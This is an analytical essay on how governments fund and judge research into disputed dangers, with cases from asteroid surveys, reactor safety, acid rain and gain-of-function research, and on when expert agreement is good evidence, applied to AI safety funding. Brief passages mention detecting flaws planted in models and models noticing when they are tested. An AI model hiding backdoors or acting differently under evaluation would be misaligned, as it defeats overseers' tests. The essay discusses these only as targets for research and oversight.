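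The government did at least close the corporation, which was probably sensible, but the drop in oil prices does not by itself show that creating it was a mistake. Insurance premiums are not wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. Alternative fuel was valuable mainly if oil stayed expensive, so whether the decision was a good one depends on how likely that looked in 1980 and whether the corporation was a cheap enough form of insurance. AI safety programmes will be hard to judge for the same reason. If no catastrophe happens, critics will call the money wasted and supporters will say it worked, and the absence of a catastrophe will be consistent with both claims.

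### Evidence beyond the famous cases

Famous programmes are a biased sample, because people remember triumphs and fiascos and forget ordinary grants. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, is a more systematic study of six federal programmes for developing commercial technology, including synthetic fuels, a supersonic airliner and the space shuttle. Cohen and Noll judged most of them failures; the main success was research on communications satellites. Once a large project employs people in many congressional districts, its supporters can keep it funded after the economic case for it has collapsed. The sample is small, and because the programmes had commercial aims, the findings apply less to basic research.

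Studies of ordinary grants are more encouraging. The effects of these grants are hard to measure because funders choose the most promising applicants, who might have done well without the money. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell therefore compared small energy firms that officials had ranked just above the cut-off for a US Energy Department grant with firms just below it. These firms should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Early-stage grants made firms considerably more likely to attract venture capital, apparently because they paid for prototypes. Larger, later grants had little such effect.

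*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, examines how medical research funding from the US National Institutes of Health affects company patents. The NIH divides its money among separate institutes, so an application can win funding in one area when an equally good one in another would be rejected. Some fields therefore receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Azoulay and colleagues traced company patents back to the research behind them and found that the extra money led to more patents, many for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

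These results support funding many modest projects early, and they fit the outcome of Japan's project, since useful knowledge often turned up where nobody had planned. They do not show that grants can produce a particular result by a particular date. Patents and venture capital are also poor measures of safety research, because companies may have no use for patents on better ways to detect dangers in their own products.

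### Which safety research meets the conditions?

The goal of solving alignment resembles the goals of Strategic Computing more than those of Apollo. Researchers disagree about what a solution would look like and still have no agreed test to confirm one. Even a complete solution would protect people only if companies used it, so governments would depend on private customers, as energy officials did.

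Some narrower tasks have a measurable end. The table gives a rough assessment of three of them beside alignment in general.

| Task | How to measure success | Is the science ready? | Who could judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make any future AI system reliably pursue what people intend | No agreed measure | No | Nobody yet |
| Find a flaw that someone has planted in a model | Share of flaws found, and number of false alarms | Partly | A separate team that plants the flaws |
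| Stop well-equipped attackers from stealing a model | Whether skilled attackers fail within a set time and budget | Partly, and expensive | Outside experts paid to break in |
| Catch orders for dangerous synthetic DNA | Share of disguised test orders caught | Largely | Officials who place the test orders |

The last three tasks would suit a purchase commitment. A government could promise to buy any tool that found 95% of planted flaws with few false alarms, and let companies and universities compete to build it. But ICOT's speed target shows the risk of setting a fixed target. A tool might become very good at finding planted flaws while missing those that arise by accident in training. The judges would have to keep changing the test, and check from time to time that tools that passed it also worked on real systems.

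For alignment itself, funders can still follow Warp Speed's example by supporting several approaches that would fail for different reasons. But alignment research does not yet have an equivalent of the clinical trial, which officials used to decide which candidates to drop. Without one, money will tend to go to whichever approach has the most persuasive advocates. Appointing reviewers who have no stake in the programme would help, as would agreeing at the start on results that would end a project.

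Deadlines are harder to set for AI because nobody knows how long alignment researchers have. Apollo took eight years from Congress's decision to the first landing, and ICOT's ten years were long enough for the industry to move elsewhere. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control covers only three years. A government that takes such estimates seriously would want some results within a year or two, and better tests are among the few it could reasonably expect that soon. They would also let it judge a larger alignment programme later.

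## What happened when governments paid to study a disputed danger?

A programme that studies a danger is harder to judge than Apollo because it produces only knowledge, and the danger may be no smaller afterwards. The same five questions apply, but timing matters even more, because research on a risk benefits a government mainly by changing decisions, and some excellent programmes changed very few.

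### Finding the asteroids

In July 1994, the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. According to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, the impact significantly spurred the agency's search for objects that might hit Earth. In 1998, Congress told NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across, a size that could cause a global catastrophe.

The search for asteroids had a numerical goal, and the science it needed already existed. Once astronomers have observed an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its orbit and say whether it will hit Earth in the next century or so. Until they find it, they can only assign it the average risk for asteroids of its size.

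Suppose an object at least 1 kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, a commonly used round figure. Before any survey, the estimated chance of an impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000. Astronomers found 911 of an estimated 981 such objects, none of them a threat in the next few centuries, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA Finds Fewer Asteroids Close to Earth*. If the missing 7% are no more likely to hit Earth than was assumed before the survey, the estimate falls to about 1 in 70,000. It falls only because the survey showed that most of the objects were harmless.

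NASA reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) described NASA as already close to the target in 2009. The search also improved estimates of the number of smaller asteroids. According to Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth*, scientists cut their estimate for objects between 100 metres and 1 kilometre from 35,000 to about 19,500.

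NASA has done less well on a second target, set in 2005, when Congress asked it to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By 2014, it had found only 10%, even though its annual budget for detection had grown from $4 million to $40 million, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). When NASA had catalogued 7,800 of an estimated 25,000 objects, it was finding about 500 a year, mostly with ground-based telescopes. At that rate, it would have needed another 29 years to reach 90%.

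The failure was at least easy to see and explain. More money for ground telescopes would not have been enough, so NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find about two-thirds of the objects within five years of its planned launch in 2027. The poor results also prompted NASA to set up a planetary defence office in 2016, whose work includes tracking objects and deflecting them if necessary. The NASA Office of Inspector General assessed the office again in *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

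The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested this system. In February 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within weeks. Such estimates often rise before they fall, because new observations narrow the range of possible paths and Earth takes up a larger share of that range until it usually drops out altogether. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a May 2025 paper on the international coordination that "retired" the risk. Governments could take the 3% seriously without panicking, because they expected better observations soon and had time to wait for them.

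### The odds of a reactor accident

The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study's summary for lay readers estimated that 100 nuclear plants together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people. It gave roughly the same chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. It cost about $4 million. Commercial reactors had never had a severe accident, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of one from the failure rates of parts.

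They started with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and drew an "event tree" that branched according to whether each safety system worked. For each system, they drew a "fault tree", which traced its failure back to the valves, pumps and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the reactor will lose all cooling about once in 100,000 years.

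Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. Both should fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the true chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. Analysts have to think of every such connection, and nobody can be sure that they have.

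The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the study, to control use of the results closely and document misuse quickly, according to NRC records. Interior Department officials thought the study gave too little attention to groundwater and earthquakes.

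The EPA was right to worry, because the summary was the part of the report that people quoted. It was widely used to show that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979). Rasmussen himself used it this way. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings, particularly about the summary, and NRC (1979) explained that his letters had led it to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis in July 1977.

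In September 1978, Lewis's group reported that the event trees and fault trees were sound and that regulators should use them more, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The NRC did not reject the whole study, and it said so to a correspondent who thought it had.

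The nuclear industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed with Lewis about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that they were probably quite pessimistic and could not be too optimistic by a factor of 4 or more. The disagreement mattered politically right away because the Carter administration was trying to speed up approvals of new plants, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* noted at the time.

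Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The study's estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melted core over that period. Even if the true rate was four times the estimate, the chance was only about 8%. One accident cannot establish the true rate, and the core only partly melted, but the accident was more consistent with Lewis's doubts than with EPRI's confidence.

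The accident also supported a finding that the study's critics had not emphasised. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident involved both a small leak and human errors. A regulator could act on this finding without trusting the study's estimate of the overall probability, which is usually less reliable than the ranking of causes. But the public argument focused on the overall probability because it was about whether nuclear power was safe enough.

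Regulators used the method much more after Three Mile Island, and in 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses in its own plants. The study did eventually improve decisions, but it had been available for more than three years before the accident made regulators take its most useful finding seriously.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

Unlike the reactor study, which was small and finished before policymakers were ready for it, the US research programme on acid rain was large and finished after they had decided. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, turn into acids in the air. According to GAO, Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to spend ten years resolving the scientific uncertainties and working out whether and how to control acid rain. The programme cost about half a billion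 dollars.

Much of the basic science on acid rain already existed. Eville Gorham and Alan Gordon had found acid rain damage in North America by 1960, and in 1972 Richard Beamish and Harold Harvey documented rapid and devastating effects on fish. Researchers still needed to find out how many lakes were affected, whether forests were also being damaged, and how much a given cut in pollution would help.

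Several agencies shared the work, and Congress soon became impatient with its progress. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO whether the programme was producing any assessments of its research. When an interim assessment appeared in 1987, critics attacked its summary for playing down the damage. For example, the summary counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was below 5, although many fish suffer at higher pH levels.

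J. Laurence Kulp, who was the programme's research director at the time of that assessment, later opposed the acid rain bills before Congress. He described them as a "crash effort" to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning plants by about half, or 10 million tons a year, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Congress still passed a law requiring a cut of about that size, and the president signed it in November 1990. NAPAP published its final integrated assessment in 1991.

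A faster programme might still not have helped much. A legislator choosing between a cut of 8 million tons and one of 10 million needed to know how many more lakes would recover and what the extra cut would cost. Detailed knowledge of a lake's chemistry helps with that choice only if someone connects it to both emissions and money. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* credits NAPAP with significant contributions to science but finds "key gaps" in the costs and benefits most relevant to policy. According to *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee called the research "unprecedented" but considered the effort only partly successful.

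Scientists could also face risks when their research contradicted the political mood. *Reason*'s *Acid Test* (1992) describes the case of Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the programme and doubted that acid rain was a catastrophe. The EPA made accusations against him, then retracted them under pressure. He had also faced a secret review that other scientists called a "sham". The EPA denied trying to discredit him, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, plainly took his side. If such treatment is common, a government cannot count on hearing from researchers whose findings it dislikes.

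#### What Europe did differently

European governments faced similar uncertainties and used a simpler tool, a computer model called RAINS. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna developed it from the 1980s. The model linked each country's emissions to where the sulphur fell, how much ecosystems there could absorb without lasting harm (the "critical load"), and the cost of reducing emissions.

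Suppose a lake district receives 25 units of sulphur a year and can absorb 10. Negotiators agree to close 60% of the gap, so deposits must fall to 16 units. One power station can cut its emissions for $300 a tonne, but only 20% of its sulphur lands on the lakes. A second can cut its emissions for $600 a tonne, and 60% of its sulphur lands there. Keeping a tonne off the lakes therefore costs $1,500 at the first station and $1,000 at the second, so emissions should be cut at the second station first, even though each tonne cut there costs more. The RAINS model did similar calculations for all of Europe, and negotiators could change the target and see what each country would have to pay.

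In a 1985 treaty, governments each promised to cut sulphur by 30%, regardless of where it fell. For its successor in 1994, they used results from the RAINS model and aimed to close 60% of the gap between deposits and critical loads. The commitments they finally accepted did not match the model's cheapest solution because governments still bargained, though they could all see the costs and damage they were bargaining over.

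The comparison is a little unfair to NAPAP. RAINS helped governments divide up the work after they had decided to act, whereas American politicians were still arguing over whether to act. The US law also let power companies trade permits to pollute, so the companies found the cheapest cuts and Congress had less need for a model to find them. Congress still had to choose the total cut in emissions, and NAPAP was well placed to help with that.

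#### The case for NAPAP

Supporters of NAPAP think it is a mistake to judge ten years of research by one vote in Congress. Peterson (2004) argues that the programme helped build a more credible scientific basis for managing forests, and that many forest scientists have not recognised this. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 law as the programme's legacy. The dates and Kulp's opposition make this claim doubtful, although the research may have kept Congress's attention on the issue.

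A better argument is that Congress still had decisions to make after the 1990 law. It asked NAPAP to keep reporting on how the law was working and how much further acid deposits would have to fall to prevent ecological damage, according to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*. NAPAP's earlier surveys gave scientists a baseline for later measurements. In 2011, the programme reported that emissions had fallen well below the law's targets at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. Without that monitoring, Congress would have found it harder to know that the predicted costs were too high.

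NAPAP also looks better financially than its reputation suggests. If the law was going to cost $20 billion, research that made it only 2.5% more efficient would repay half a billion dollars. NAPAP could therefore have been worth its cost even if it served the 1990 decision badly. It would probably have been more useful to Congress, without losing much of its scientific value, if it had produced rough estimates of costs and benefits by 1987 and revised them every year or two.

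### When the research may be the danger

Unlike acid rain research, some virology research could increase the danger it studies, because it alters pathogens in ways that could make them more harmful or more contagious. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that this gain-of-function research is meant to predict how viruses will evolve and to help scientists design vaccines and other countermeasures. Opponents think an altered virus could escape and start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

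The dispute became public in 2011, when two teams with US funding made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for this kind of work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It allowed such funding again in December 2017, with extra review.

Both sides could agree that, as far as lives are concerned, the research is worth doing if it reduces the risk of natural pandemics by more than it adds through accidents. If natural pandemics on the scale of Covid happen once a century, the natural risk is 1% a year. A research programme with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of starting such a pandemic must reduce the natural risk by at least a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, to break even. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, it must reduce the natural risk by at least a tenth, to 0.9%.

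Neither number is known with any confidence. Viruses have escaped from laboratories, as SARS did in Beijing in 2004, but laboratories have kept poor records of smaller accidents. The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody can tell how much later a vaccine would have arrived without a particular experiment. During the funding pause, the US government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess both. Gryphon could compare the risks of altered and natural strains, but it had too little data on accidents to estimate absolute risks reliably, and it mostly described the benefits in words. Although the assessment was careful, the government could not use it to determine whether the research passed the test.

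In May 2025, President Trump ordered new restrictions on the research, although the dispute was still unresolved. At the signing, US National Institutes of Health (NIH) director Jay Bhattacharya said the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident, according to Reason (2025). The following month, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in force, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

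The policy was late and is dated 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research anywhere. The ban covers research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

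For less clear-cut proposals, the scientist must first declare in writing whether the work could lead to one of the seven outcomes. If the scientist says it could, a panel at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national body then has 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency. Members of the national body must have no conflicts of interest, and the body may check up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. These rules partly settle who judges the risk, but the scientist applying for funding still makes the first judgement.

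Critics of the ban think it could make the country less safe. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would impede the response to future outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar fears among infectious disease and biosafety experts. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules think the vague wording could add to the confusion.

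The policy's wording leaves a lot to judgement. A project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. Two reviewers who agree about the biology could therefore classify the same experiment differently. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own requirements, due within 120 days, by 17 November. A laboratory doing useful and fairly safe work could lose more than a year to the suspension.

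The ban also covers only federal money. Private companies can continue the work, although institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must report it. Officials say they would need new legislation to stop it everywhere. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology but have not banned its use in hazardous projects. If dangerous work moves from public laboratories to private ones, the government will have less influence over it.

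### A reserved share for ethics

The Human Genome Project set money aside to study the dangers of its own research. Scientists expected to spend about $3 billion over 15 years mapping human genes. Their work raised the prospect that employers and insurers would one day use genetic tests against people. When the project began in 1990, its leaders reserved 3% of the research budget for ethical, legal and social questions. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), no earlier project had done this.

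Congress later raised the minimum for NIH's part of the work to 5%. The funding has continued since the project ended, and in fiscal 2023 it came to $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). That is more than twice CAISSI's annual budget, although far fewer people fear a catastrophe from this field than from AI.

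A fixed share is simple, and the money grows with the science budget. It also gives scholars a reason to specialise, because they can expect funding for years. But nobody has to use what they find. Thomas Murray, a member of the programme's working group, warned in 1992 that the public might rely too much on the programme, which had no power to regulate and no authority to decide what ought to be done.

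By 1994 the ELSI programme had spent almost $20 million, and an Institute of Medicine volume included a chapter on it subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?". The ELSI Evaluation Committee was appointed in 1996, and its *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended a separate advisory committee on genetics and public policy in the health secretary's office, close to the people who could act on its advice. In 1998 the health department set up a narrower committee, on genetic testing.

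Supporters of the programme can point to a lasting field of research and to the 2008 law that stops American health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Researchers it funded had studied such discrimination for years. But patient groups had also campaigned for a law, and Congress might well have passed one without the research. The programme never had a goal precise enough to show whether it had succeeded, such as a list of decisions it was supposed to inform.

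Dolan, Lee and Cho, looking back over the programme's history, ask whether science policy in the public interest can be done with a share of the genome institute's budget. A scholar who concludes that some genetic research should slow down is asking the institute to do less of its main job, which is to advance genomics. Under a percentage rule, a smaller research budget would also mean less money for the scholar's own field. Such an arrangement can discourage awkward questions even if nobody censors anything. A reserved share would be more useful if someone outside the institute chose the projects and the officials responsible for policy had to reply publicly to the findings.

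## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

Officials who cannot check the research behind a warning often ask how many experts agree with it. Congresswoman Ansari's question about how many more engineers and scientists had to give warning implied that each additional expert adds weight. Sometimes that is true, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much weight each one adds.

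### Counting experts

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes Condorcet's jury theorem and its modern descendants. Condorcet's theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members' mistakes are independent of one another, the majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

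The same arithmetic can make a crowd less accurate than one judge. If a question is misleading enough that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority view among 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the judges being independent. Two judges have a correlation of 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, and a correlation of 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With a correlation of ρ between each pair, n judges provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For 101 judges and a correlation of 0.2, that is 101/21, or about five.

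| Judges, each right 60% of the time | Correlation between each pair | Roughly equivalent independent judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 101 | 0.05 | 17 | 80% |
| 101 | 0.2 | 5 | 68% |
| 1,001 | 0.2 | 5 | 68% |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size provides no more evidence than five independent experts would. An official who already has 101 such opinions would probably learn more from one expert with different training and data than from another 900 like them.

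The approximation can mislead, because the majority's accuracy depends on the pattern of errors as well as their correlation. Suppose all the judges copy the same source on one question in five and decide independently on the other four. The correlation is again 0.2, but the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 98%). *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) shows that positive correlation makes a jury of equally able members less reliable, and that adding members to such a jury can reduce its accuracy until it passes a certain size.

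Experts' errors are correlated for ordinary reasons. People who trained in the same departments tend to share blind spots. If a hundred researchers rely on one company's test results, a flaw in the tests misleads all of them. Researchers who depend on the same funder may avoid the same conclusions, and employees of AI companies may own shares whose value depends on the answer. Selection can also bias a group toward concern, since people who resign from a laboratory in protest are more worried than the colleagues who stay.

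### Choosing between rivals

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject directly. Extra supporters for one side count only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A listener who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 80% on hearing the endorsement. A second endorsement, from an equally reliable expert who studied the question separately, should raise it to 94%.

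Suppose a listener who has heard the first expert thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. Agreement from a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes leaves that estimate at 80%, and so does agreement from a thousand such disciples. A disciple who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for true and false claims. But if a colleague checks the reasoning, and agrees with 90% of the first expert's true claims and 60% of the false ones, the colleague's agreement raises the estimate to 86%. Experts who talk to each other can therefore still provide extra evidence, as long as they are more likely to agree with true claims than with false ones.

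Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general. One possible exception is the case of a guru whose followers chose him because he had often been right before. A large following would then be some evidence that he is reliable.

Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence, which an official could apply to Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the 2026 break-ins. The first is how they argue. The official may be unable to check what either says about neural networks, but could notice if one kept answering the other's points and got no answers back. Speed and polish are weaker signs, since people can practise them. Credentials do not help here, because both are eminent in the same field.

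LeCun's company is developing a rival to language models, and this interest counts slightly against him. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well, but the gap is large enough to justify some suspicion.

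Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out when an eclipse will happen, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Hinton's and LeCun's claims about human extinction can't be checked this way in time to be useful, but their claims about what language models will be able to do next year could be. An official might reasonably press both of them for more predictions of that kind.

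### What happened when someone kept score

Experts' track records are often disappointing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003, according to WNYC Studios. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

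In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, forecasters in general overestimated the chance of change, and experts did so more than amateurs. Overconfident forecasters also tended to be more prominent in the media, so a minister who picks advisers from television may be selecting for overconfidence.

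People often go too far and cite the study to show that experts are useless. In his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that although experts were bad, others were worse, and simple algorithms beat them all. But an algorithm needs a record of similar events, which exists for elections but not for AI catastrophes. Because the study covered political and economic forecasts, it has little bearing on whether an engineer can tell what an AI model does today. It is more relevant to whether that engineer can predict how AI will affect society in ten years. Tetlock's later work for the US intelligence community, however, suggested that good forecasters can be found and trained.

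### Judging the testimony

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out whom to believe on many scientific questions. The layperson first ranks speakers by expertise, from other laypeople, through scientists in unrelated fields, to leaders in the relevant field. They then look for signs of dishonesty, such as selective use of data or a financial interest in the answer. Finally, they check whether speakers submit their work to their peers and respond to criticism.

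That last check requires less knowledge than it might seem to. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still see that the first speaker hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

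Anderson applies the method to climate change. In one survey of the research literature, 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The dissenters spoke readily to the press, but they had either not submitted their objections to scientific journals or failed to get them accepted. A layperson could find all this through Wikipedia and its links.

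The method is harder to use on frontier AI. Much of the evidence appears in company reports that no journal has reviewed, and it is unclear whether the leading expert on an AI catastrophe would be a computer scientist, a virologist or a specialist in security. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, but a finance minister has to set a budget in the meantime. Some philosophers are more pessimistic about the whole approach. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to assess rival experts will not reliably end up with better-justified beliefs.

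### When a consensus rests on knowledge

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but the actual cause was bacteria. In 1984, Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel prize with Robin Warren for discovering the bacteria's role. Anderson's method would probably have favoured the acid theory, since supporters of the bacterial theory had much lower professional standing.

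Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, uses this case to show that several unrelated biases can push people towards the same mistake. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1954. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In the jury theorem's terms, each doctor was more likely to be wrong than right on this question, so asking more doctors would only have made the wrong answer look more secure.

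Miller argues that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that make this likely. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, and nobody may ignore or suppress contrary evidence. The people who agree must also be socially diverse, including in their sources of funding. Ulcer researchers probably met the first condition but did worse on the second, because they dismissed repeated challenges. The commercial interest in antacids raises doubts about the third.

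Miller also thinks Goldman puts too much weight on independence. Researchers who divide up a problem and rely on each other's results are far from independent, but together they may learn more than they would alone. This seems right for well-run science, and it makes the diversity condition more important, because researchers who rely on each other's results can also repeat each other's mistakes.

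Experts do not agree on how dangerous AI is overall, so Miller's conditions are more useful for narrower claims, such as the claim that models can often detect when someone is testing them. If company, government and university researchers all found this with different methods, on models from different developers, an official would have good reason to believe it.

### How much evidence is enough?

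Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot settle the facts and leave all value judgments to politicians. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

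Suppose a scientist must declare an AI system either dangerous or safe. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from missing a real danger, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Declaring it dangerous does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a scientist should declare a system dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two scientists who agree that the probability is 5% could therefore give opposite verdicts without disagreeing about the evidence.

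Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. A pathologist examining borderline slides of rat liver must decide which to count as cancerous. Counting them makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes the study more likely to miss a danger. AI evaluators face the same choice when a model gives a false answer that could be deception or confusion.

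Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists can avoid these value judgements by stating their uncertainty and wording their findings carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. An adviser can say that the probability is between 3% and 8%, and leave the minister to choose the threshold for calling the system dangerous.

Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. A scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that this is the probability, and could be wrong about that too. The adviser can widen the range to be safer, but a range from 0 to 50% would be of little use to a minister. Betz's advice still works well for a final report, where the authors can consider each of the few sentences that matter, but less well in the laboratory, where researchers make hundreds of small judgements that no summary can list. Evaluators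 could at least publish their rules for borderline cases and show how the result changes under a stricter or looser rule.

### What exactly do they agree on?

In 2007 the IPCC reported that the Earth was warming, and that there was at least a 90% probability that human activity had caused most of the warming. Someone could accept both claims and still oppose a carbon tax. Mills (2023), in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, makes the related point that policy in a democracy has to respond to many pressures besides evidence, including popular opinion.

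The jury theorem best fits agreement on a finding, because there is a right answer and experts should do better than chance at identifying it. Agreement on a probability is harder to assess, because the outcome of a single event cannot show whether 10% was a good estimate. Agreement on a policy may be weak evidence about the facts. A researcher who fears extinction and an economist who fears unemployment could both sign a letter calling for a pause, even if each thinks the other's reason is mistaken.

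Complete agreement can be a reason for suspicion. To adapt one of Miller's examples, suppose that 100 experts each have a 95% chance of accepting a true claim, independently of the others. The chance that more than 90 accept it is about 97%, but the chance that all 100 do is only 0.6%. If a large panel reports no dissent, then probably the question was unusually easy, the members share an influence, or someone has hidden their disagreements. Miller describes how geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses in the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report on radiation, partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty and partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves.

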